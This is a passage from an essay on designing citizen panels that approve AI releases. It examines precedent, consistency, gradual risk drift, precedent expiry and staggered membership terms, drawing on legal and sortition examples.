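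English planning law has a less strict version of the rule. Planning inspectors individually decide appeals over proposed buildings. In *North Wiltshire District Council v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1992), Lord Justice Mann held in the Court of Appeal that an inspector may disagree with a colleague's earlier decision, but should first consider the importance of consistency and then give reasons for departing from that decision. His practical test was whether deciding the new case in a particular way necessarily means disagreeing with some critical aspect of the earlier one. A short explanation may be enough for a disagreement about a building's appearance, while other disagreements need a longer one.

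Under this test, a panel that refuses B because of its extra tools does not contradict the specimen decision on A, so it only has to point out the difference. A hypothetical system D matches A in every recorded respect. If a panel refuses D because two weeks of testing is too short, it is siding with the nine members who lost on that point in March, and it would have to admit this and explain why the minority was right.

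American administrative law is even more permissive. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, had long tolerated a single stray swear word on live television, but in 2004 it decided that even one could be indecent. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that an agency changing its policy must know that it is doing so, believe the new policy is better and have good reasons for it, but does not have to show that it is better than the old one. The agency must give a fuller explanation if it now contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

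Justice Breyer argued in dissent that the commission should have explained why it *changed* its policy, not just why the new one was reasonable. His test suits rotating panels better. In a close case, sensible citizens can give decent reasons for either answer, so if a panel had to justify only its new answer, every panel could start again. A panel that departs from an earlier decision should say what it thinks the earlier panel got wrong, whether that was a fact, the meaning of the standard, or the weight of one consideration against another. If the earlier panel got nothing wrong but circumstances have changed, it should say what changed.

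In a 2012 sequel to the Fox case, the Supreme Court set aside the commission's findings against the broadcasters because they had not had fair notice of the new policy when the programs aired. A developer that copied A's safeguards could make a similar complaint if a panel refused its system. The panel should not approve a system it believes is dangerous just because the developer was surprised, but it could explain what is now missing and give the system priority for a new hearing once the developer has made the changes.

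Someone also has to check whether a panel has explained its departure from precedent. Reviewers could confirm that the explanation names the precedent and answers its decisive reason, without deciding whether they agree. If it doesn't, they could send the case back to the same panel before the members go home, because reviewers who substituted their own answer would become the approval body. English courts normally send a defective planning decision back to be made again, whereas the Japanese court chose the new sentences itself.

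### Whether precedent defeats the purpose of citizen panels

A few days after the 2014 ruling, an editorial in The Japan Times (2014) accepted that the ruling might restrain lay judges from imposing ever harsher sentences, but warned that "too much emphasis on precedent" could defeat the system's purpose. The objection grew stronger in February 2015, when the Supreme Court for the first time upheld rulings that overturned death sentences imposed by panels with lay judges (The Japan Times, 2015). Each of the two cases involved one person killed in a robbery.

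In *2013 (A) 1127*, the Supreme Court of Japan replied that fairness between defendants is part of what it means to judge someone. A panel considering a death sentence must therefore know which factors past courts treated as important, and why, before it begins to deliberate. In a concurring opinion, Justice Chiba anticipated the complaint about citizen participation. He pointed out that the legislature deliberately kept appeals to professional judges when it created the lay-judge system, but added that those judges should not change a sentence merely because it differs from their own view of what is right. Panels need to understand what he called the "essence" of past decisions, but they do not have to follow them.

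The details of that case make the reply harder to accept. The defendant had served 20 years for killing his wife and setting a fire that killed one of his children. Six months after his release, he killed a 74-year-old man during a robbery. The lay-judge panel gave great weight to his having killed three people in all. The high court compared him with others who had killed one person in a robbery and been sentenced to death largely because of their records. Most of them had been on parole from a life sentence or had earlier committed a very similar crime. His earlier crimes came from a family quarrel and despair, so the higher courts gave his record less weight. Chiba himself thought the panel's view understandable. The panel and the higher courts disagreed about which similarities matter, which is a value judgment that people might reasonably want citizens to make.

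In the other case, the Supreme Court of Japan's *2013 (A) 1729*, the high court had found that judges tended to avoid the death penalty when a robber killed one person without planning to. The defendant had also committed a string of violent robberies and sexual attacks within about two weeks. The panel thought these crimes outweighed the lack of planning, but the Supreme Court did not find that persuasive either.

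Appeal judges in Japan let some lay-judge decisions stand. The Japan Times' *Landmark ruling on lay judge case* (2012) describes a unanimous Supreme Court decision to restore an acquittal in a drug-smuggling case. The court held that appeal courts should respect lay-judge rulings as far as possible. Justice Shiraki wrote at the time that lay-judge trials should have some latitude in both findings and sentences. In a separate opinion in the 2014 child abuse case, he explained that this latitude assumes the panel has deliberated properly. He suspected that the panel's professional judges had not explained to the lay judges why past sentences mattered. Umeda doubts that a better explanation would necessarily have persuaded them.

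Shiraki also gave what may be the best answer to the editorial. If panels understand the pattern of past sentences and still depart from it often enough to change it, then the public's sense of justice has changed the law in the right way. This works in a country with hundreds of lay-judge trials a year. An AI approval body that decides ten applications a year would take a long time to establish a new pattern, and by then the systems would be different, so it needs a quicker way to correct a precedent that citizens no longer accept.

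The equal-treatment argument is also somewhat weaker outside criminal law. A company that has to delay a product suffers much less than a person sentenced to death, and refusing its system is not a punishment. But the company still deserves a reason if a competitor's system was approved, and under the duty to explain departures, the panel would have to give one.

### Following precedent until a larger body changes it

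Federal appeals courts in the United States use the strictest rule. They usually hear cases in panels of three judges drawn from a larger court. Once a panel publishes an opinion, later panels of that court must follow it, even if all three judges think it is wrong. Normally only the Supreme Court, the full court, or a change in the law can free them from it. Full-court review, called *en banc* review, requires a majority vote of the court's active judges and happens in well under 1% of cases. The Ninth Circuit, the largest of these courts with 29 judgeships, normally replaces the full court with the chief judge and ten other judges drawn by lot.

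Judges have found ways to soften the rule. They designate most of their opinions as nonprecedential, so they are not binding in later cases. A panel that dislikes a precedent can interpret it narrowly, or follow it and urge the full court to reconsider. In the Seventh Circuit, based in Chicago, a panel that wants to overrule a precedent can send its draft opinion to all the active judges, and may go ahead unless a majority votes to rehear the case.

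These courts show that small, changing panels can apply one body of law for decades. But their judges are permanent colleagues with legal training, and the binding part of an opinion is a point of law. A citizen panel's decision mixes interpretation with findings about one AI system, and its members leave when they finish. No full court of citizens exists to correct the decision, so somebody would have to draw a larger panel to do so.

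According to its bylaws, Meta's Oversight Board exists to make "principled, independent decisions about important pieces of content", and small panels of its members decide most cases (Oversight Board, 2025). Under its charter, past decisions have precedential value, and panels are to treat them as "highly persuasive" when the facts and policies are substantially similar (Oversight Board, 2023). This is stronger than a duty only to explain, but weaker than the rule in an American appeals court, where past decisions bind later panels. The full board also sees a panel's draft before publication, and a majority can send the case to a new panel.

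Checking drafts this way stops an unusual panel from setting a precedent that most members reject. However, it depends on standing members who know the earlier cases, which the board has because its appointees serve for years. An approval body could ask several hundred citizens to review a panel's draft, but they would not have heard the evidence.

### Preserving an unrepresentative first vote

Binding precedent makes later panels follow the first one, even if the first one disagreed with the public. In the earlier example, where 55% of the public supports a release, about 31% of 25-member panels would refuse it. If one of those panels comes first, every later panel must also refuse similar releases.

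The table extends this example to a long series of similar releases. It shows what happens when a panel that disagrees with the previous decision still follows it 0%, 50%, 90%, or 100% of the time.

| How often a panel follows a decision it disagrees with | Share of decisions that differ from the previous one | Average run of refusals, once a panel has refused |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 42% | 1.4 |
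| Half the time | 21% | 2.9 |
| Nine times in ten | 4% | 14 |
| Always | 0% | No end |

In the first three rows, about 31% of decisions are refusals in the long run, while in the last row there is a 31% chance that every decision is a refusal. Precedent in this model makes decisions more consistent but not more representative, because it only groups the unrepresentative ones into longer runs. Precedent works better if panels depart more readily from mistaken decisions than from sound ones. Written reasons make that more likely, because later panels can test them.

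Mistaken approvals can also come in long runs. If 45% of the public would support a release, the first panel would have about a 31% chance of approving it. If it did, developers would rush to build similar systems before anyone corrected the mistake.

Panels that are free to depart from past decisions may still repeat them many times in a row. In a 1992 paper, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that when people choose one after another, they can rationally copy earlier choices and disregard their own information. Everyone may then follow the first few people, who knew no more than anybody else. A tenth panel that sees nine approvals may take them as nine independent judgments even though seven of the panels were mostly deferring to the first two. Private notes that members write before searching the register would help, because they show how many panels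 were inclined to approve before they knew what others had done.

If precedents do bind, panels could still help correct them. A panel that disagreed with a precedent would follow it but record, by a vote, that it would have decided differently. Two such objections would send the question to a larger panel. In the 55% example, 69% of panels would object to a mistaken refusal, so the second objection would come after about three panels on average. If the precedent were an approval that most of the public supports, 31% of panels would object, so the second objection would come after between six and seven panels on average.

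### When consistent members make inconsistent decisions

A panel that decides by majority vote could contradict itself over a series of cases even if its members never changed and each was perfectly consistent. Frank Easterbrook, a law professor who later became a federal appeals judge, made this argument about the US Supreme Court in his 1982 article "Ways of Criticizing the Court", in reply to critics who complained that the court's decisions did not fit together. He drew on the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about the limits of voting rules to argue that no court that decides this way can guarantee a consistent series of decisions.

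For example, a panel divided into three equal groups might consider a system that can make payments. The panel could approve the system without conditions, approve it only if users confirm each payment, or refuse it.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the system | Approve freely | Require confirmation | Refuse |
| Worries about mistakes | Require confirmation | Refuse | Approve freely |
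| Distrusts confirmations | Refuse | Approve freely | Require confirmation |

Members of the third group would rather refuse the system, but they think confirmations are worse than having none because users click through them and then get blamed.

Each ranking makes sense, yet two-thirds of the panel prefer requiring confirmation to refusing, two-thirds prefer approving without confirmation to requiring it, and two-thirds prefer refusing to approving without confirmation. Suppose one developer offers confirmations, and the panel approves because the only alternative is refusal. A second developer asks to drop the confirmations it already has, and the panel agrees. A third asks to release a system without confirmations, again with refusal as the only alternative, and the panel refuses. These decisions conflict even though no one on the panel has changed their mind.

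Binding precedent would end the contradiction by preventing the third vote. The first two decisions imply that approving freely is better than refusing, so the third developer would win. But the lasting rule could be to approve freely, require confirmation, or refuse, depending on which two comparisons came first. Easterbrook saw that precedent has this effect in courts, where the order of cases depends partly on chance and partly on the litigants' strategy. Developers could also influence the order, because they choose what to apply for and when.

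This problem differs from the doctrinal paradox, in which the votes on the criteria conflict with the vote on a single release. It also can't arise if every member sees confirmation as a compromise between the other two options, because then nobody ranks it last and the majority's preferences can't go in a circle. There is some evidence that deliberation helps. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean studied deliberative polls in a 2013 paper. In these polls, random samples of citizens discuss an issue and answer questions before and after. The study found that discussion tended to bring people's rankings closer to a common ordering, and that the effect was clearer on issues that had received less public attention.

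To guard against inconsistent majority votes, panel members can rank all the realistic options instead of voting only on the two that an application presents. If the majority preferences form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), the decision should record that, and later panels should treat the decision as weak guidance. Decisions also vary because the members change, so auditors who find a contradiction between two panels should check the members' rankings before attributing it to who was selected.

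### Drift through small steps

Precedents can also lead gradually to a result that no panel would have chosen, even when each decision is consistent with the one before it. Suppose a panel may approve a release that is up to 10% riskier than the last approved one, on the grounds that such a small difference doesn't matter. After n steps, the permitted risk is 1.1ⁿ times the original, which is more than double by the eighth step and about 6.7 times by the twentieth.

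Members might not notice a single step even if they looked for it, because tests of dangerous capabilities are rarely precise to within 10%. The basic reason model would not stop the drift either, because all ten systems would have the same factors, so approving the first would require approving the tenth. An occasional safer release doesn't lower the limit if developers can choose which precedent to cite, since they would cite the riskiest approved system.

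Something similar can happen between companies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. The conditions included publicly acknowledging the change and finding that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Even with such conditions, if several developers adopt this rule, each one that weakens its safeguards can give the next a reason to do the same.

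The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used approval by comparison for decades. Under section 510(k) of the federal drug and device law, a manufacturer can get a medical device cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called its *predicate*. Most such applications involve no new clinical trial. The FDA may have cleared the predicate by comparing it with a still older device. The chain can lead back to devices sold before 1976, when Congress created the system, and manufacturers never had to prove to the FDA that those devices were safe.

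"The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant" (2013), by Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg, traces the ancestry of DePuy's ASR XL hip through 95 devices and more than five decades. Surgeons had stopped using some early metal-on-metal hips in that ancestry because they failed so often. The FDA cleared the ASR XL without a clinical study. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after registry data from Britain showed that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years.

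One traced failure can't show how often approval by comparison goes wrong, and many devices cleared this way have worked well. The lack of clinical testing may have mattered more than the length of the chain. But an Institute of Medicine committee concluded in 2011 that the process was not designed to establish that devices are safe and effective, and recommended replacing it. In 2016 the FDA required manufacturers of metal-on-metal total hips to submit evidence of safety and effectiveness in order to keep selling them.

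Software changes faster than hip implants, so an AI approval body could build a chain of 95 comparisons in far less than five decades. The body will probably still need a quick procedure for minor updates, since convening a full panel for every bug fix would be impractical. The 510(k) history suggests that even the quick procedure should require some evidence about the new version itself.

### Fixed reference points and expiry dates

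The most direct protection against drift is to compare every release with the same reference point. If the limit for the first release is 10% more risk than system A, the same limit applies to the tenth. The reference point could be a threshold in the approval standard or one of the past systems that evaluators keep for retesting.

A fixed reference can become wrong as the world changes. If anyone can already download a system that gives the same dangerous help, refusing another one may protect nobody. If attackers have improved, a level of risk that was acceptable in March may be too high by June. Panels therefore need to be able to revise the reference, but they should do so as a separate question, with the original level and all the increases since then in front of them. Otherwise they will change it bit by bit while deciding whether to approve particular releases.

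A limit on each release also doesn't limit the total risk. If the risks simply add up, A and ten later systems that each match it carry 11 times A's risk. If each system is 10% riskier than the one before, they carry about 18.5 times A's risk. A society that cares about its total exposure would need a separate limit on it, and panels would need to know how much of that limit earlier approvals had used.

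Expiry dates would make panels judge systems afresh instead of relying on old decisions. An approval could expire, so that the developer has to apply again to keep the system on the market. The European Union's 2017 regulation on medical devices limited certificates to five years, whereas a 510(k) clearance has no expiry date. Alternatively, only the precedent could expire, so that System A would stay on sale but its approval would stop counting in favor of new systems after a certain date. This costs developers less and is enough to keep panels from judging new technology by old decisions.

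Letting precedents expire limits drift but doesn't prevent it. If panels approved four systems a year, each 10% riskier than the last, the permitted risk would rise by 46% in one year and more than double in two. Expiry helps only if the next panel judges a release directly against the standard, because a panel that automatically renewed old precedents would let the drift continue. Precedents about capability should probably expire sooner than precedents about values. A finding that a test result is safe may be out of date within a year, while a judgment that payments should require a user's consent could last much longer.

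Developers who know when a precedent expires can also time their applications, waiting for it to lapse if they dislike it or hurrying to apply before then if it helps them. They gain less by waiting if the precedents on one subject expire at different times. A panel can still read an expired decision for its reasons, but it does not have to explain why it decides otherwise.

### Reopening a decision after an incident

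Some precedents should lose their force before they expire. The technique that got past A's monitoring in August met the March panel's condition for changing its answer. The approval body could suspend the precedent as soon as evaluators confirm such a result, without waiting for a panel. A new panel would have to decide separately whether A should stay on the market, after hearing what the developer has done to fix the problem.

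Suspending the decision on A isn't enough if later panels relied on it. Lawyers handle this with citators, indexes that show which later cases followed a decision and whether a court has since overruled it. The register should record the same links, so an incident involving A flags every approval that depended on A's monitoring.

A 2023 study in *JAMA* by Kush Kadakia and colleagues examined medical devices under the FDA's most serious class of recall, which covers problems that could cause serious injury or death. Where the researchers could identify the predicates (the earlier devices cited to support authorization), 44% of the recalled devices had at least one predicate with a recall of the same class. In a comparison with matched devices, those with such a predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a serious recall themselves. The study can't prove that relying on a recalled predicate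 caused the later problem, since some types of device are riskier than others. It does show that a device with a known failure can still be used to support the approval of a new one.

Developers should also be able to have a refusal reopened, since a mistaken refusal rarely produces an incident that would trigger reopening. They would need new evidence, for example that a comparable system has been in use abroad for a year without the harm that the panel feared. Without that requirement, developers could use reopening as another way to reapply until they got a sympathetic panel.

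Hindsight bias also leads people who know that something went wrong to overestimate how foreseeable it was. A panel reopening A should therefore review the March panel's evidence before learning about the incident. Members could note how they would have decided in March, then consider whether the new facts change their answer. This would distinguish a bad decision from a reasonable one that turned out badly. In either case, the precedent should lose its force if the facts it relied on no longer hold, but only a bad decision casts doubt on the March panel's reasoning about the standard.

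### Larger panels for conflicts

When two panels reach opposite answers and neither explains the difference, later panels can't follow both. A larger panel could settle the conflict, as the full court can when panels of a US federal appeals court disagree. This would be most useful for a general question, such as whether outside tools count against a release, because the answer could apply to many systems. Rehearing both releases in full would take longer and give later panels less guidance.

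The larger panel should deliberate in separate groups. With 55% public support and the earlier correlation of 0.05 between votes in the same room, a single panel of 25 would side with the majority of the public only about 63% of the time. Twenty separate groups of 25, pooling their 500 votes, would do so about 93% of the time. The larger panel is therefore a much safer source of binding rules, though it could still get a close question wrong.

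The approval body could require ordinary panels to follow a larger panel's answer until it expires or another larger panel changes it, but let them depart from each other's decisions if they explain why. The larger panel might sit once a year and take the questions on which panels had recorded the most serious disagreement, including splits in the noise audits. Convening 500 people is expensive, so the larger panel shouldn't hear every appeal by a developer.

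Developers will keep submitting releases while a conflict between precedents waits for the larger panel. Several American circuits tell judges to follow the earlier of two conflicting decisions, which is simple but favors a panel only because it decided first. For AI releases, it would be better to choose the precedent based on whether the release can be undone. If a developer plans to publish a system's weights, the stricter precedent should apply in the meantime. If the developer will run the system on its own servers and can withdraw it, a panel could approve it under the more lenient precedent, but only until the larger panel decides.

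## Overlapping the terms of panel members

A panel that follows precedent usually relies on a written decision because the members who made it have left. An approval body could instead replace only some of a panel's members at a time, so that newcomers serve with people who heard the earlier cases. These *overlapping terms* make consecutive panels more alike. The effect is much weaker for panels further apart in time, and part of the benefit depends on newcomers deferring to veterans.

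### What overlap does to the vote

Suppose the approval body replaces a third of the panel after each round of cases. Consecutive panels then share two-thirds of their members, panels two rounds apart share one-third, and panels three rounds apart share none.

A panel of three that decides by majority illustrates how overlapping terms reduce disagreement. In this example, the public is evenly divided about a release, and returning members vote the same way on a similar release. If one member leaves, the replacement can change the outcome only when the two who stay are split, which happens half the time. The replacement votes differently from the person who left half the time, so the old and new panels disagree in 25% of cases. They disagree in 37.5% of cases if two members leave and in 50% if all three leave.

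For larger panels, we use the margin, which is yes votes minus no votes. The correlation ρ between two panels' margins equals the share of members they have in common. If the margins are roughly normally distributed, we can picture them as one random point's positions along two arrows separated by an angle of arccos(ρ). The panels disagree when one position is positive and the other negative, which happens with probability arccos(ρ)/π. This probability doesn't depend on the number of members, so a bigger panel doesn't help when the public is evenly divided.

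The table gives the results, along with exact binomial figures for a panel of 27 and a release with 55% support. The last column shows a panel whose members also serve three rounds but all leave together.

| Rounds between decisions | Even split, a third replaced each round | 55% support, a third replaced each round | Even split, everyone replaced every third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 27% | 23% | 17% |
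| Two | 39% | 33% | 33% |
| Three or more | 50% | 42% | 50% |

Returning members may change their minds. If they repeat their earlier vote only 90% of the time, disagreement between neighboring panels rises from 27% to 32% when the public is evenly split.

Surprisingly, the last column shows that neighboring decisions disagree more often under staggered replacement (27% of the time) than when all members leave together (17%, averaged over the cycle). When all members leave together, the same panel usually makes both decisions, and a wholly new panel takes over only every third round. Staggering replaces one large chance of a reversal with three smaller chances that add up to more. However, it prevents an abrupt change on a known date, which a developer whose release was refused could wait for.

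Most of the consistency gained from overlapping terms comes from letting people serve longer. Staggering the terms adds to it only if veterans influence newcomers. In the extreme case, where newcomers always adopt the veterans' majority view and keep it, the panel never changes its answer, even after every original member has left. That answer would then be a binding precedent, but with no written rule and no way to appeal to a larger panel. Whether overlap is a good idea depends largely on whether newcomers learn from veterans or merely give in to them.

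### Existing bodies with changing members

Several bodies of citizens keep some members on or serve long terms, but only one of those in the table decides individual cases.

| Body | Members | Replacement | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution Review Commissions, Japan | 11 | About half every three months | Can force a prosecution |
| Citizens' Council, East Belgium | 24 | Eight after each citizens' assembly | Chooses questions and follows up answers |
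| Civil grand juries, California | Usually 19 | Yearly, but up to 10 may stay for a second year | Investigate and report |
| Planning Review Panel, Toronto | 28 at first | New panel after two years | Advised city planners |
| Climate Citizens' Assembly, South Korea | 200 | Not fixed by law | Advises the climate commission |

Japan's Prosecution Review Commissions, which date from 1948, review prosecutors' decisions not to charge suspects. Fukurai's *A Step in the Right Direction for Japan's Judicial Reform* explains that each commission consists of eleven randomly chosen local citizens, and that their decisions were only advisory until the reforms that also created lay judges. Since 2009, a commission can compel a prosecution if at least eight members vote for it twice, with a chance for the prosecutors to reconsider between the votes.

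Members serve six months, and about half leave every three months. With half the members in common, the formula gives 33% disagreement between successive commissions on an evenly balanced case. But a case that returns after five months can come before eleven different people. This happened to the politician Ichiro Ozawa, whom prosecutors had declined to charge over his political funding reports. A Tokyo commission voted for prosecution in April 2010, and a commission with none of the same members did the same in September. The second commission knew what the first had decided, so its vote was not an independent check. A court acquitted Ozawa in 2012.

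East Belgium, a German-speaking region of about 77,000 people, has the best-known staggered body. Its parliament created a permanent Citizens' Council in 2019. The council chooses a question, and a separate citizens' assembly of 25 to 50 people, newly drawn by lot, deliberates and makes recommendations. *Designing a Permanent Deliberative Citizens' Assembly* (Niessen and Reuchamps, 2019) explains that the council draws its members by lot from people who have served on an assembly. The original plan gave them 18-month terms and replaced a third every six months. David Van Reybrouck, a Belgian writer who helped start the scheme, said in an interview reposted as *The Ostbelgien Model* that eight people leave at a time so that the council does not become like a real parliament.

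According to Mehr Demokratie's *When sortition becomes an institution*, the eight longest-serving members now leave after each assembly. The region holds about one assembly a year, so a member who stays for three assemblies serves about three years, twice as long as originally planned.

*The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) is the main evaluation. It reports that a healthy turnover took time to establish, partly because of the pandemic, but that good habits of deliberation have slowly developed in the council. Members have also become more assertive, arranging informal meetings with ministers to ask what has happened to earlier recommendations. Two of the researchers helped design the scheme, so they are well informed but not entirely detached. The study did not measure whether overlap made decisions more consistent, which would be hard to do because each assembly normally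 gets a different question.

Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) describes one subject that came up twice. A citizens' assembly proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools in 2022, and a later group argued for a total ban, which took effect in 2025. The second group may have had better evidence, or opinion may have changed. Either way, having a council with overlapping members did not prevent the recommendation from changing, because a new group of people made it.

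California's civil grand juries spend a year investigating local government and publish reports that officials must answer. Judges usually screen the volunteers before a random draw, and state law lets judges keep up to ten jurors for a second year. If ten of 19 stayed, the formula would give 32% disagreement on an evenly balanced question, but judges may keep fewer or none. A more useful model is the rule that a grand jury may not adopt an earlier jury's recommendation without investigating the matter itself.

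Toronto's panel was more like the arrangement in the last column of the first table. Residents chosen by lot served together for two years and advised on many planning questions, and then the city drew a new panel. Members had time to learn the subject, but each new panel started with no experienced members.

South Korea's assembly is too new to provide much evidence about rotation. Mehr Demokratie's *The citizens’ assembly that is here to stay*, an article labeled as AI-generated, reports that the 200 members first met in May 2026. A planning group of 20 members chose three questions from 690 proposals, and the other 180 are working on recommendations due by the end of the year. The assembly is permanent by law, but the law does not specify when new members should replace the first 200 or whether any of them may stay.

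These bodies show that staggered replacement can work. They are weaker evidence that it keeps approvals consistent, because a council that chooses questions can benefit from experience without applying one standard to successive applicants. The Japanese commissions are more like approval panels, but they review a prosecutor's decision about one suspect, and their members leave so quickly that overlap can't do much for consistency.

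### How quickly members should rotate

In *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures*, Guerrero (2021) proposes replacing the US Congress with about 30 legislatures chosen by lottery, each responsible for one policy area. Each would have 300 members serving three-year terms, with 100 replaced every year. Members would meet for two sessions a year, each beginning with evidence from experts, so they would have time to learn their subject well.

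Guerrero also thinks lottery-chosen members would be harder to buy than elected politicians. A lobbyist can cultivate a senior politician for decades, but a member chosen by lot has no campaign to fund and leaves after three years. He suggests paying members perhaps $500,000 a year if they avoid prohibited contacts and accept monitoring for gifts and favors even after they leave.

This argument supports lotteries over elections more than it supports three-year terms over three-month ones. Guerrero himself worries about what would keep policy coherent as members rotate. His suggestions include political parties, which might give debates some continuity, and sunset clauses, under which laws expire. He doesn't claim that keeping two-thirds of the members each year would be enough.

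Guerrero's 2024 book *Lottocracy* proposes giving veteran members extra responsibilities. According to a review in Boston Review, each legislature would have 450 members, and the 300 in their second or third year would choose which proposals to consider. A separate body of veterans would oversee the selection of experts. The reviewer objects that a three-year limit still throws away expertise, and asks why Guerrero's own reasoning wouldn't justify life terms. The reviewer also doubts that a representative group would agree to serve for three years, since someone who runs a small business or relies on a grandparent for childcare may have to refuse even a generous salary. Longer terms may therefore make panels more consistent with each other but less representative of the public.

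In *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate*, Owen and Smith (2018) respond to a proposal for a lottery-chosen legislative chamber with terms of up to five years by arguing for much faster rotation. They expect long service to concentrate power in a few experienced members, particularly those with committee posts, and outside interests to target the same people. Members chosen by lot would face the same lobbying as elected politicians, but without a party to watch over them and share the pressure.

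Owen and Smith's evidence is mainly historical. Athenian jurors served on a case for one day. Members of the city's Council of Five Hundred served for a year, but groups of members took turns holding the main responsibilities, each for a tenth of the year, and a different member took the chair every day. Owen and Smith know of no powerful body chosen by lot that lacked regular rotation. This lack of precedent is a reason to be cautious about long terms, but it also means there is no record of them going wrong.

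They would instead train a pool of about 6,000 people and draw an assembly of 150 to 300 from it for each issue. Nobody could serve in two consecutive sessions, and a new pool would take over every year or two. Two assemblies of 200 drawn independently from this pool would have only about seven members in common. They would disagree 49% of the time on an evenly balanced question, so a shared pool alone barely improves consistency.

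Larger panels make up for this on less balanced questions. With 55% public support and independent votes, two separate panels of 201 would disagree 14% of the time, compared with 23% for neighboring panels of 27 that share two-thirds of their members. (Discussion in a single room would reduce this advantage, as the earlier calculations on correlated votes showed.)

In a chapter of *Should a Citizens' Assembly Complement the European Parliament?* (Bauböck and Nicolaidis, 2025), Owen and Smith warn that a body dealing with many issues will start trading favors. This matters less for an approval panel, which only judges releases and so has fewer favors to trade. Their concern about lobbying matters more, because the same few wealthy developers will keep applying. If one developer applies every four months, a member serving a single case can help it once, while a member serving three years can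 help it nine times. The developer therefore has much more reason to find out who the longer-serving member is and what they want.

The two sides agree more than they seem to about how to use experienced members. Guerrero would have them choose the agenda, and Smith and Owen's 2025 chapter suggests that former jurors could do so for later juries, as in East Belgium. An approval body could likewise let former panel members choose which unresolved questions go to the larger annual panel. Their experience would help them see which conflicts keep causing trouble, and they would not vote on releases.

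### When veterans lead newcomers astray

A newcomer may find it hard to challenge someone who has already judged several systems. Velghe and colleagues observe that participating once often doesn't give people enough confidence to take charge. This is a good reason to let people serve more than once, but it also suggests that first-time members will be at a disadvantage beside veterans.

Experience can also shift decisions in one direction. In a 1985 study of criminal trials in Kentucky, Ronald Dillehay and Michael Nietzel found that juries with more experienced jurors were somewhat more likely to convict, though the study could not prove that experience was the cause. If experience makes AI panel members stricter, or more relaxed about risks that have not yet materialized, the approval rate will depend on how many experienced members are serving, and overlap will add one source of noise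 while reducing another.

Veterans may also pass on a mistake. Suppose one member of the March panel remembers that the panel "decided tools don't matter", although the written decision on A expressly left that question open. The newcomers considering B weren't there and may believe the account. Such an oral account is worse than a bad written precedent because it leaves no record for the developer to challenge or auditors to check.

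To prevent this, the approval body could require veterans to cite the passage in the register whenever they rely on an earlier case. It could also adapt California's rule by letting a panel repeat an earlier finding about safeguards only after examining the evidence for the new system. Newcomers should speak first on each criterion, and a different member should chair each day. East Belgium has a milder rule on chairing, which bars anyone from chairing its council for more than six months.

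The private notes can also reveal deference. If newcomers move toward the veterans' view in most disagreements and veterans rarely move toward theirs, the newcomers are probably deferring, though the veterans may simply have better arguments. A stronger test would be to give the same case to two panels, one with veterans and one without, and compare how far the newcomers on each panel moved.

### Keeping experience without overlapping votes

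Two or three former members could return as non-voting advisers to answer questions about why an earlier panel imposed a condition, or which expert's evidence turned out to be confusing. The approval body should choose them by lot and include at least one dissenter if the earlier panel was divided. Advisers can still sway the result, so they should leave before the panel deliberates. They would also have to take no pay from developers, which is harder to enforce once their panel service has ended.

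A handover meeting needs even less of the veterans' time. The outgoing panel could spend a day with the incoming one, going through what was hard to understand, which questions it wished it had asked, and what it left undecided. The meeting should come before newcomers receive any application, so that nobody can lobby them about a pending case. A public summary of the meeting would let developers correct mistakes. California law again offers a partial model, allowing one grand jury to pass the evidence it has gathered to the next. Nobody appears to have tested how advisers or handover meetings affect consistency, and both would compete with permanent staff as a source of memory.

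The most direct solution is to have one panel decide a batch of similar releases. If A and B had come before the same panel in the spring, the members could have compared them and discussed whether the extra tools mattered. According to Mehr Demokratie's survey of permanent bodies, the Finnish city of Turku already asks one randomly selected panel to consider several issues over time, though that panel deals with city policy.

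Batching delays decisions. If ten applications a year arrive at regular intervals and the panel waits for four, the first applicant waits 3.6 months and the average wait is 1.8 months. The approval body could limit this delay by closing each batch on a fixed date, however many applications have come in. Batching also lets a single unrepresentative panel decide every case in the batch. In the earlier example, the 31% chance of a mistaken refusal would become a 31% chance of mistakenly refusing every similar release in the batch. Batching therefore works best with a larger panel than a single case would require.

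### Choosing a term length

The approval body should first set the term as a number of cases, then convert it to months. If each member decides c cases and the body receives N applications a year, the term is 12c/N months. Each year, the body needs N/c times the panel size in new members.

The table assumes ten applications a year, a panel of 27, five days of initial training and five days per case.

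| Cases per member | Days of service | Share of time spent on training | Term | New members a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 1.2 months | 270 |
| 3 | 20 | 25% | 3.6 months | 90 |
| 6 | 35 | 14% | 7.2 months | 45 |
| 12 | 65 | 8% | 14.4 months | About 23 |

Having each member serve on three cases instead of one halves the share of time spent on training and cuts recruitment by two-thirds. Beyond three, each additional case saves less and adds to the burden on members. Owen and Smith note that even the longest citizens' assemblies on complex constitutional questions have needed no more than 25 days, which would allow four cases here. Three or four therefore seems a sensible starting point. Asking for twelve would probably exclude many people with demanding jobs or families, and would give lobbyists more than a year to try to influence those who accepted.

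If panel members serve for a set number of cases, the length of their terms depends on how often applications arrive. With four applications a year, a three-case term lasts nine months. With 40, three cases arrive in less than a month, too fast for one panel to spend five days on each. The body would then need several panels at once, and should send similar releases to the same panel where it can.

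The term should also depend on how far apart similar releases arrive. If competitors usually submit comparable systems within two months of each other, a panel that serves 3.6 months will often review both. If the gap is usually a year, no reasonable term will cover it, and the body will have to rely on written reasons and precedent.

East Belgium's change from replacing members every six months to replacing them after each assembly shows the advantage of counting cases. A calendar term can expire before members have used what they learned, or keep them on for too many cases when applications surge. A term that ends after a fixed number of cases also makes it harder for developers to wait for a new panel, because the changeover date depends on when other companies apply. The body would still need a maximum term, perhaps a year, in case too few applications arrive.

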